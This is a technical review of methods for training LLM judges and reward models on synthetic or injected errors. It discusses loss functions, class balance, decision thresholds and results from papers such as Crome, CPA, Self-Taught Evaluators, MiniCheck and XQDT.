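The clearest evidence that harmless examples help comes from reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a training method called Crome, which starts from existing pairs of better and worse answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The paper calls the results causal augmentations. Crome also adds neutral augmentations, which are pairs of answers that the reward model should score equally.

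Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of the other, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The training loss has two parts:

- For a pair with a preferred answer, the loss is −log σ(Δ), with Δ measured from the preferred answer. It falls as that answer's lead grows.
- For a tie, the loss is −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]. It is lowest when the two scores are equal.

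For example, two tied answers with equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If one scores 2 points higher, the loss rises to 1.13, so training brings the scores closer together.

Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making neutral pairs. The simplest is to paraphrase an answer. Another is to rewrite the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style. The most unusual is to keep both answers and change the question. For example, two answers that give different closing times for a museum would become a tie if the question were how to boil an egg, because neither answers it.

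Every version with neutral pairs beat training on causal pairs alone. Changing the question gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. Matching the content did best on reWordBench, which adds paraphrases, odd punctuation and other mostly harmless changes to the same pairs. Srivastava and colleagues say that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content and produces less variety of style than real answers have.

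With Gemma-2-9B as the reward model, Crome was more accurate than ordinary training on reWordBench (73% against 60%) and RewardBench (88% against 81%). It was slightly less accurate on held-out pairs from the original training collection (74.0% against 74.6%). One would expect this pattern if ordinary training had picked up shortcuts that work only on familiar data.

The method of changing the question doesn't transfer directly to a pointwise judge, which would have to mark both museum answers incorrect. Such a judge needs the paraphrases and other rewrites, despite their risks.

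### How many wrong answers, and of which kinds

A training set can easily end up with too many wrong answers, because one correct answer can produce several damaged ones. In *FormalRx*, Wang and colleagues used about three damaged statements for every correct one. The correct statements were all unedited originals, so the training set had no correct statements with harmless edits to balance the many edited wrong ones.

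In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe training an early version of Themis, a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, on scores from GPT-4. Because about 56% of these scores were 4, Themis gave far too many 4s. Its scores differed from human scores by 1.07 points on average, while GPT-4's differed by 0.87. After they removed some of the examples scored 4, Themis's average difference fell to 0.91. Their other measure, which gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for a score one point away, improved only from 0.455 to 0.467.

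Themis was not trained on injected errors, but the same thing can happen with two labels. When a judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it predicts the label that was more common in training, so a larger share of wrong answers in the training set makes it flag more answers as wrong. An equal number of right and wrong answers is a reasonable starting point, and the balance should also hold within each question. If the museum question appears with one right answer and three wrong ones, the judge can lower its loss by associating the question itself with "incorrect".

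The frequencies of natural errors seem a sensible starting point for the mix of error types, but rare types may need more examples for the judge to learn from. Removals should probably make up more than their natural share because judges are so poor at detecting them. The developer can test the mix by retraining without one type and seeing which errors the new judge misses.

Such tests are worth running because the effect of a mixture is hard to predict. Hu and colleagues trained ten judges, each on 800 examples from a single kind of task. All ten beat the untrained model overall, but training on translation or programming examples made the judge worse at those same tasks. They attributed this to flaws in the GPT-4 judgements. Adding more randomly chosen examples didn't reliably help. Their best judge was trained on 3,200 selected examples and slightly outperformed one trained on the full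 set.

The instructions in the judge's prompt should vary too. Hu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the grading criteria and also trained their judge, Themis, with different criteria and scoring scales. Its average difference from human scores fell from about 0.70 to 0.68 on both of their tests. The improvement is small, but a judge trained on one prompt may also fail when a user changes the wording.

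### What the judge learns to write

#### A verdict alone

The simplest target is one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Let y be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p be the probability the judge assigns to "incorrect". The cross-entropy loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For the museum answer with the 19:00 closing time, y is 1. If the judge assigns "incorrect" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the judge's weights to lower the average loss.

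A language model writes text in tokens, so longer targets need a more general form. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the target, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the judge predicts the next token from the prompt and the earlier part of the target. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the judge doesn't have to learn to write the question or the reference. If the target is a single verdict token, this loss is the same as the one above.

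#### An explanation, then a verdict

Injected errors make it especially easy to train a judge to explain its verdicts, because the record of the edit already contains the explanation. The target for the altered museum answer could be "The reference gives a closing time of 18:00, but the answer gives 19:00. Incorrect." The explanation must come before the verdict to influence it. Correct answers need similar explanations, such as "The opening time, closing time, Monday closure and price all match. Correct." Such explanations may be most useful for removals, because they train the judge to check the reference fact by fact instead of looking for a suspicious phrase in the answer.

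In *FormalRx*, the judge is trained to output a verdict, the type of error, the faulty piece of code and a corrected statement. The 8-billion-parameter version located the error correctly in 75% of held-out examples and gave an acceptable correction in 73%, up from 40% and 46% before training. Wang and colleagues tested it on injected errors of the same kinds as in training, which is the easiest case.

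When a judge is trained to explain its verdicts, most of the loss can depend on how closely it reproduces the wording of the explanation. In the museum example, the verdict is only one word out of 14. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem in Themis by using two losses. They kept cross-entropy for the scores and the required format, where every token must be exact. For the explanation, they compared numerical representations of the predicted and target words, so that a near-synonym was penalised less than an unrelated word. The average difference from human scores fell from 0.684 to 0.673 on one test and from 0.676 to 0.652 on the other.

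Instead of writing explanations from a template, a developer can have them written by a model that has been given the verdict. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) did this for a judge that picks the best of two to four answers about an image. To make the wrong answers, a model chose the most likely kind of mistake for each question and worked it into the correct answer. The mistake could be misreading the image, leaving out important information, reasoning badly or stating something false. A text-only reasoning model then received a description of the image and a hint about which answer was best, and wrote an explanation as if it had worked this out unaided. Some explanations still mentioned the hint, so another model removed those references.

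A model that is given the verdict can invent a reason for it, especially when it has seen only a description of the image. Removing the hint from the text doesn't make that reasoning valid. With injected errors, a developer can catch invented reasons by checking whether the explanation names the recorded error.

Pi and colleagues trained the judge on about 3,000 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 more questions. The judge wrote several judgements for each question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was 0.9 for choosing the right answer plus 0.1 for the right format. This stage needs only the known label, not written explanations. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed GPT-4o by 9.9% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judges for answers about images.

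#### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on two outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a judge, these can be two judgements of the same answer. For the museum answer with the 19:00 closing time, the preferred judgement points out the conflict and ends in "incorrect", while the rejected one claims that every fact matches. The judge's own mistakes make good rejected judgements because DPO then trains it against errors it actually makes.

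DPO compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. With x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

The difference in square brackets measures how much training has raised the preferred output's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the difference grows to 10, the loss falls to 0.31. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

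Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, used DPO with deliberately hallucinated answers to train HaluCheck, a pair of small hallucination detectors. They took 17,000 training pairs from MedHallu (medical questions) and HaluEval. They used MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model, to estimate how well the source supported each hallucinated answer, then dropped answers that scored below 0.25 as too obvious and ordered the rest from easy to hard.

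The detector with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.76 on MedHallu when trained in this order, compared with 0.69 in random order. F1 combines the share of errors that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Training on deliberate hallucinations also worked better than training on a model's ordinary failed answers, but the test consisted of deliberate hallucinations, which favours training on them.

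The smaller detector's results show that F1 can be misleading. It had an F1 of 0.66 on MedHallu with an accuracy of only 53%, whereas flagging every answer in a balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67.

Pandit and colleagues also leave it unclear what their detectors learned to prefer. They first define the two outputs as the "factual" and "hallucinated" verdicts, but their diagram and algorithm pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one and always mark the correct answer as preferred. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write good answers, which may not make it better at flagging bad ones. To train a judge, a developer should apply DPO to judgements rather than answers.

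Variety in the training data also mattered. When trained on MedHallu alone, the larger detector reached 78% accuracy on MedHallu but only 59% on HaluEval. When trained on HaluEval alone, it reached 79% on HaluEval and 64% on MedHallu. Training on both collections gave 78% and 77%.

### Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation

Researchers at Huawei developed Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA) in 2026 for small judges that accept or reject one answer at a time. Ordinary training examples are answers to different questions that differ in topic, length and style as well as correctness. A small model can't easily learn from a few hundred of them which difference decides the label. CPA adds pairs of answers to the same question, where one answer meets the grading criterion and the other doesn't.

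*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* describes these steps:

1. Take a labelled answer from the training part.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a partner answer that should have the opposite label. For a correct museum answer, this could be a version with the 19:00 closing time. For an incorrect one, it would be a corrected version.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picks the answer that meets the criterion, once in each order. If either choice contradicts the original label, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
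4. Each pair that passes becomes two training examples, one for each order of the answers.
5. Qwen3-8B trains on these examples and the original single answers together. In use, it sees only one answer at a time.

Rewriting in both directions prevents the shortcut described earlier. Because the labels are balanced, the rewritten answer is the better one in about half of the pairs, so the judge can't use the editing model's style to pick the right answer. CPA therefore has less need for harmless edits than a method that only damages answers.

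The judge learns to write an explanation before its verdict. To get these explanations, the researchers sampled judgements from Qwen3-8B and kept two that reached the right verdict for each answer. They used an explanation from DeepSeek-R1 only when Qwen3-8B couldn't reach the right verdict.

The training sets are small. The published counts imply 396 to 700 labelled answers per criterion, because each single answer appears twice, once with each explanation. The counts also imply that 85% to 99% of these answers had an accepted partner. The rate was lowest for factual correctness, where 89 of 578 answers had no accepted partner. These 89 may have been the subtlest cases.

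#### Results by criterion

The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They compared CPA with training on single answers only, training on pairs only, and merging the last two versions by averaging their weights. The scores are macro-F1, in which the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong answers count equally:

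| Criterion | Untrained | Single answers only | Pairs only | Merged | CPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool calls | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
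| Factually correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

CPA performed best on every criterion, but most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on the labelled single answers. Adding the pairs raised scores by another 2.5 points on average. Training on pairs alone helped little, probably because pairs don't teach the judge where to set its threshold.

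The paper reports no separate figures for right and wrong answers, even in its appendices, so readers can't tell whether CPA caught more errors or raised fewer false alarms. A macro-F1 of about 90 could come from a judge that catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, or from one that catches 84% and flags 3%.

The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons too:

- CPA's training set was nearly twice as large as the set of single answers, and the number of passes through the data was the same. Some of the improvement may come from more training.
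- Each version had only one training run. The reported spread comes from repeating the test, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would vary. That matters for the gains of about 1 point on harmful content and tool calls.
- The researchers didn't try adding the partner answers as single examples with their new labels. This is the simplest form of error injection, so the experiment can't show whether the pairwise format was necessary.

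The two criteria closest to fact-checking, hallucination and correctness, have the least natural test answers. The hallucination test comes from HaluEval, where a language model was instructed to write most of the wrong answers. The score of 99.6 on this test may partly reflect how those answers are written. The correctness test takes its wrong answers from TruthfulQA, where people wrote them by hand to match common misconceptions. The two safety tests use responses from models, but they measure whether content is acceptable, not whether it is true.

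In the correctness test, the training data may also reveal test answers. Each TruthfulQA question has one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers split the data randomly by answer rather than by question, so a question's wrong answer can be in the training set while its right answer is in the test set. CPA then writes a correct partner for the wrong answer, and that partner may closely resemble the right answer in the test set. Training on single answers adds no such partner, so this leak could account for some of CPA's lead on correctness.

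The researchers also tested larger models without training them on these criteria. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average of these, 78.6, though both it and GPT 5.6 beat CPA on tool calls. The comparison gives CPA an advantage because it had learned each collection's labelling habits from hundreds of examples. Still, it shows that a small trained judge can be the better choice for a narrow task.

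#### Why merging two judges did worse

Merging worked better than joint training for Prometheus 2, an earlier open-weight judge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* proposes that the curvature of the loss explains the opposite result, in which joint training worked better.

For any one weight in the model, the loss has a lowest point. If the loss rises steeply on both sides, its curvature is high and the exact value of the weight matters a lot. If the loss is nearly flat, the value hardly matters. Single answers and pairs each have their own lowest point, θ_single and θ_pair, and their own curvature, h_single and h_pair. With w for the share of single answers in the training data, joint training settles at

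θ_joint = (w h_single θ_single + (1 − w) h_pair θ_pair) / (w h_single + (1 − w) h_pair)

Suppose w is 0.5 and the loss is lowest at 0 for single answers and at 10 for pairs. If the curvature is 9 for single answers and 1 for pairs, joint training settles at 1, close to the lowest point of the loss with the higher curvature. With the curvatures reversed, it settles at 9. Merging in equal parts gives 5 both times because it ignores curvature. Merging therefore moves some weights far toward their best values for pairs, even though the loss on pairs barely depends on those weights.

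The two answers in a CPA pair share a question and should be alike in length and style. The loss on these pairs should therefore have high curvature for weights that separate right from wrong and low curvature for weights that deal with style. Its minimum should also be close to that of the loss on single answers, since a judge that grades both answers correctly will also pick the right one. Prometheus 2 learned its two skills from separate collections, which suits merging because the two models had partly unrelated errors, and averaging cancels some of them.

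The explanation is plausible, but the results support it only indirectly. The formula is an approximation that assumes partner answers differ in little except whether they meet the criterion. The paper's own example doesn't fit this assumption well, because it pairs a 33-word reply about how to pickpocket someone with a 48-word refusal in an entirely different tone. The audit checks which answer meets the criterion, but not how similar the two are.

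The comparison may also be slightly unfair to merging. The researchers tried weights of 25%, 50% and 75% for the single-answer judge, and 75% was best on every criterion, so a higher weight might have done better.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

CPA's closest forerunner is *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a pairwise judge without any human preference labels. A language model changed the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the new one, rather than damaging a good answer to the original. In the museum example, the new question might be when the café is open and what lunch costs. A good answer to that is a poor answer to the original question, even if everything in it is true.

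Asking directly for a bad answer was less effective, giving a RewardBench score of 80.7 compared with 83.8 for changing the question. The bad answers it produced may have been too easy to recognise. But changing the question mainly trains a judge to notice off-topic answers, and a judge that has to catch a wrong closing time needs wrong answers that stay on topic.

The judge supplied its own explanations, as in CPA. For each of about 20,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements, kept one that chose the intended answer, and dropped the prompt if none did. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on the results, used the new judge to write the next set of judgements, and repeated this for five rounds:

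| RewardBench category | Before training | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |

The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0, so the synthetic pairs were at least as good on this benchmark. The reasoning score improved little, although all the training prompts came from that category. In a separate one-round comparison, pairs of right and wrong solutions to school maths problems raised the reasoning score to 83.0, against 81.6 for the changed questions. The wrong solutions were natural errors that a model had made, found by comparing its final answers with the known ones. On MT-Bench, another test, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

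Wang and colleagues filtered the training pairs with the same judge they were training, so their method discards both pairs with bad labels and pairs that are too subtle for the judge. Later rounds recover some of the subtle pairs as the judge improves. CPA uses a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, to check the labels and supply an explanation when the small judge, Qwen3-8B, can't. It can therefore keep pairs that Qwen3-8B gets wrong if DeepSeek-R1 gets them right.

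## The effect on accuracy and on error recall

Training on injected errors can make a judge catch more wrong answers and still lower its accuracy. When most answers are correct, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can add more mistakes than a large rise in error recall removes.

### How accuracy can fall while recall rises

Let p be the share of wrong answers in use, R the judge's error recall and F its false-alarm rate. Accuracy is then pR + (1 − p)(1 − F). If training changes R by ΔR and F by ΔF,

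change in accuracy = p × ΔR − (1 − p) × ΔF

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Retraining on injected errors raises its recall from 50% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 2% to 8%:

| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 18 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 86% |
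| Precision of flags | 74% | 53% |

The formula gives 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.06 = −0.024, so accuracy falls by 2.4 points. The retrained judge catches 30 more errors but rejects 54 more correct answers. Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway, because a judge that accepted all 1,000 answers would score 90% while catching no errors.

The two effects cancel when p = ΔF / (ΔR + ΔF), which is about 17% in this example. If more than 17% of the answers are wrong, the retrained judge is more accurate. When half the answers in the test set are wrong, accuracy equals balanced accuracy and rises by 12 points. The same retraining could therefore appear in a paper as a gain of 12 points or a loss of 2.4 points, depending on the test set.

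### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Recall can rise because the judge has become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or because it now needs less evidence before it replies "incorrect". A developer can get the second effect without new training data by lowering the judge's threshold for that reply.

Injected errors tend to make a judge readier to flag answers because wrong answers are more common in the training set than in use. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

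ln [P(wrong | answer) / P(right | answer)] = ln [P(answer | wrong) / P(answer | right)] + ln [p / (1 − p)]

The left side is the log-odds that the answer is wrong. The middle term measures the evidence in the answer, and the last term depends only on the share of wrong answers. The last term is −2.2 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0 when 50% are, so a judge trained on a balanced set overstates the log-odds by about 2.2 when only 10% of answers are wrong.

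For example, suppose a museum answer has features that are three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. In a balanced set, the probability that it is wrong is 75%, so the judge should flag it. Where only 10% of answers are wrong, the odds that it is wrong are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 and the probability is 25%, so the judge should accept it. Subtracting 2.2 from the log-odds of a judge trained on the balanced set corrects for this difference, as does raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Both corrections assume that the judge's probabilities were accurate for the training mixture and that wrong answers in use resemble those in training. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so choosing the threshold on natural validation answers is safer.

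A developer can separate the two causes by recording the judge's probability of "incorrect" for every test answer and calculating R and F at many thresholds. Plotting R against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a judge along its curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher "incorrect" score than a random right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

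A rough calculation for the example above assumes that the judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width:

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Error recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2% | 50% |
| Original, with a lower threshold | 8% | 74% |
| Original, with the threshold that balanced training would produce | 15% | 85% |
| Retrained | 8% | 80% |

Lowering the original judge's threshold would have raised recall by 24 of the 30 points gained. The other 6 come from better discrimination, and AUROC rises only from 0.93 to 0.94. Readers can therefore learn little about the value of the training data from a reported rise in recall from 50% to 80% unless the report compares the judges at the same false-alarm rate.

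### Training with and without injected errors

No published study appears to train the same judge with and without each of the four edits and report both accuracy and error recall. The main results for CPA and FactCC use macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, which combine missed errors with false alarms. A few other studies come closer to this comparison, but each tests something slightly different.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) trains a process reward model, which grades each step of a line of reasoning, on medical questions. When the researchers left out the constructed errors, the training data contained only correct reasoning, so the model learned to accept every step and its error recall fell to zero. Any judge trained without wrong examples would do this, so the result doesn't show that injected errors are better than natural ones.

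A more useful comparison is between training on the constructed errors with and without expert review. Over three pairs of training runs, skipping the review lowered error recall by 6.55 ± 2.45 points and raised the false-alarm rate on fully correct reasoning by 3.54 ± 0.91 points. But AUROC on the damaged reasoning fell by only 0.82 ± 0.18 points, so much of the lost recall there probably came from a shift in the threshold.

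Removing evidence from the source has a clearer effect. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains a fact-checker on both ordinary examples and claims whose supporting evidence is missing. On FEVER, its score for behaving correctly when evidence is missing was 99.1 with the missing-evidence examples and 10.8 without them. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 10.8, because the model relied on information learned in training and kept its verdict when the evidence was missing. A judge that does this could do well on an accuracy test while barely using the source.

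The method depends on removing all the evidence. When the researchers dropped the step that looks for evidence the annotators had missed, the evidence-selection F1 on another dataset, Climate-FEVER, fell from 66.7 to 41.3. Without that step, some supporting text stayed in the source, which made the new labels wrong.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a threshold. It trains an encoder, a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, to give equivalent answers similar numbers and different answers dissimilar ones. The average AUROC depended on the negatives:

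| Training | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.679 |
| Matching answers only | 0.650 |
| Plus answers to other questions as negatives | 0.705 |
| Plus wrong answers to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |

Same-question negatives worked better, which supports injecting errors into answers that stay on topic. But the wrong answers here were mistakes the same model made naturally, and the encoder measures similarity instead of giving verdicts.

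*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tests models that must reply "unanswerable" if a passage doesn't contain the answer. It compares training on real passages that lack the answer with training on blank ones, using the same questions for both. According to its title, the choice of negatives still matters after calibration, so adjusting the model's outputs can't fully make up for poor negatives.

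### MiniCheck and the effect of tuning the threshold

The most informative test of synthetic errors comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which trains small models to decide whether a document supports a claim. It makes claims unsupported by removing facts from the document.

One version of the method starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the museum's closing time, these could be "The museum closes two hours after the café" and "The café closes at 16:00."
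3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all of these sentences, which supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If the remaining facts don't fill the gap, this document no longer supports the claim.
5. The program combines the atomic facts into smaller claims and pairs them with both kinds of document. A claim about the price remains supported when the café's closing time is missing.

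The other version starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time and checks which facts still have support. Each version supplied about 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing collection of entailment questions, and fine-tuned Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter model.

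MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on about 13,000 human-labelled claims from ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker. Most of the claims were unedited model outputs. MiniCheck cost less than 1/400 as much to run as GPT-4.

The researchers also trained the same model without the 14,000 synthetic examples:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy, fixed threshold | Balanced accuracy, threshold tuned for each dataset |
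| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI only | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| ANLI and synthetic examples | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

The synthetic data adds 14.8 points at a fixed threshold, but only 6 when both models can use a suitable threshold for each dataset. Those 6 points are good evidence of better discrimination. The other 8.8 still have practical value, because a developer may have no labelled answers to tune a threshold with. *MiniCheck* doesn't report error recall separately, so it isn't clear whether the synthetic data mainly helped the model catch errors or avoid false alarms.

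Adding either version of the synthetic data alone gave most of the benefit, with a balanced accuracy of 71.5% or 72.7%. The data helped even though three of the researchers checked 80 examples and found that about one in five was mislabelled. Many of these were borderline cases, and individual annotators also disagreed with the final labels 12% to 15% of the time.

*MiniCheck* also compares its method with ordinary error injection. GPT-4 summarised news articles and inserted errors into the summaries, producing another 7,000 examples. On held-out examples in which a claim depended on two sentences, a model trained on these injected errors did worse than chance. A model trained on deletions from human-written documents did well on the same test, although it hadn't seen examples of that kind either. The test favours any method that removes support from a document, but it shows that training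 on altered claims doesn't teach a judge to notice missing evidence.

MiniCheck was once the best small fact-checker, but a later version with 7 billion parameters and newer models such as FaithLens have since outperformed it, and GPT-4 is now a very weak baseline. MiniCheck's comparison with and without synthetic data is still useful because few later papers report results at both fixed and tuned thresholds.

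### When natural errors are already plentiful

Injected errors may add little if a developer already has many natural ones. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model for subjects such as law, biology and history. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions and Llama-3.1-70B find the first bad step in each, which gave them 47,163 natural errors. They checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right.

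They then tried "counterfactual augmentation". They gave Llama-3.1-70B a correct solution and two error types chosen at random from five, and had it choose a step and rewrite it with one of those errors. The five types were contradicting an earlier step, adding something irrelevant, misstating a fact, making a false assumption and misreading the question. None of them removes a step. The method produced 73,829 wrong steps, more than the number of natural errors.

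Training on these augmented steps did not significantly improve results. Under one method of choosing answers, results were slightly better in subjects far from mathematics, but Zeng and colleagues left the augmented steps out of their main model.

Zeng and colleagues used the reward model to choose among several solutions to a question and measured how often the chosen answer was right. One of their methods picks the solution with the highest score. If training lowered every score without changing their order, this method would choose the same solutions, even though a judge with a fixed threshold would flag many more errors. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large gain in discrimination, but it doesn't show what happened to error recall. They also describe no check that the rewritten steps were really wrong, so bad labels could explain some of the disappointing result.

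### Results by type of error

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) gives the most detailed results by error type. Its judge compares a text with a list of facts written as triples, such as (museum, closing time, 18:00). It labels each fact correct, omitted or incorrect, and lists any extra facts it finds in the text.

Most of their edits change the list and leave the text alone:

- **Omitted:** they add a related fact to the list, such as the museum's founding year, so the text now leaves it out.
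- **Extra:** they delete a fact from the list, such as the price, so the text now contains an unsupported claim. They also join two related texts and keep the facts for only one.
- **Incorrect:** they change a value in the list, such as 18:00 to 19:00, or swap the subject and object of a fact.

One example can have several errors. The program shuffles the facts and sentences afterwards, so their order doesn't reveal the edits. In an audit of 180 examples, 94% contained the intended error with the right label, and 86% had no additional unlabelled errors.

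These are the scores on held-out synthetic examples from WebNLG, a collection of facts from Wikipedia with matching descriptions:

| Judge | Omitted, F1 | Incorrect, F1 | Extra, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 51.8 | 52.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 95.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 96.9 | 79.2 |

The size of the gap is misleading because a reported fact counts only if its subject, relation and object all match the expected wording exactly. The fine-tuned judges had learned WebNLG's wording, but a prompted judge could find the right extra fact and get no credit for it after calling the relation "ticket price" instead of "cost".

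Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also tested the judges on machine-written restaurant descriptions that people had labelled as having missing or added content. The published precision and recall imply these numbers for every 100 descriptions that really had each fault:

| Judge | Missing content: caught | Missing content: false alarms | Added content: caught | Added content: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
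| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 82 | 152 | 80 | about 1,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 84 | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Older entailment method | 90 | 42 | 33 | 73 |

For missing content, the fine-tuned judge matched the recall of a much larger prompted model with about a quarter of the false alarms. It was therefore better at telling errors from correct content, although the two models differ in more than their training. For added content, the fine-tuned judge caught far fewer errors than the larger model because it rarely flagged anything. Training on injected errors can evidently leave a judge with low recall even for an error type in its training data. However, the human labels for added content are unreliable, with an agreement of only 0.10, where 0 is chance. The older entailment method also did well, helped by hand-written templates for this narrow subject.

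In a third test, people checked the errors that judges reported in KELM, a large collection of automatically written descriptions, and added any that the judges had missed. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had a precision of 69% and a recall of 74%, while the larger, prompted GPT-5.1 had 64% and 87%. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 68.9 and 68.1, with 95% confidence intervals about 19 points wide. A developer who needs high recall might still prefer GPT-5.1.

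Omissions are usually the hardest errors for a judge to detect, but in *XQDT* they were much easier than extra content. This is probably because the judge has a list of required facts and must label each one, whereas it has to extract any extra facts from the text itself.

*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) found the same advantage for answers that should present every argument in an explicit list and no others. The researchers started with 312 error-free answers, then added an argument to the list to create an omission or removed one to create an unsupported claim. This gave them 667 examples. On the synthetic tests, their classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.986 for omissions and 0.977 for unsupported claims.

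Errors appear to be harder to detect in free text. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) tests a detector on 1,354 synthetic cases, and the detector was wrong on 163 (12%). It did well on additions and changes of order but had lower recall for removals. Some removed details were still implied elsewhere in the summary, so a few of these misses may be labelling errors. A developer who wants a judge to catch removals should consider turning the reference into a checklist, whatever data the judge is trained on.

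### Telling a judge to look for omissions

A change of prompt can have much the same effect as training, for better or worse. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, edited step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about images. They removed a necessary step, contradicted an earlier one or invented a detail, then tested three prompts for detecting the errors:

| Prompt | False alarms on clean explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
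| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also says to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types in the prompt raised the recall of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. The judge could apparently detect many of the omissions already but had not counted them as errors. Developers should try this before paying for training. They should also use the better prompt for the untrained judge when comparing it with a trained one, because otherwise some of the apparent benefit of training may come from explaining the task.

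Instructing the judge to look for a missing premise did more harm than good. The judge caught 11 percentage points more of the omissions, but it also flagged half of the clean explanations and missed more of the other errors. If 10% of explanations had an omission and the rest were clean, the instruction would lower accuracy from about 80% to 54%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a judge with the second prompt could catch about 95% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 50% by lowering its threshold. The extra instruction therefore seems to have made the judge worse at distinguishing explanations with omissions from clean ones.

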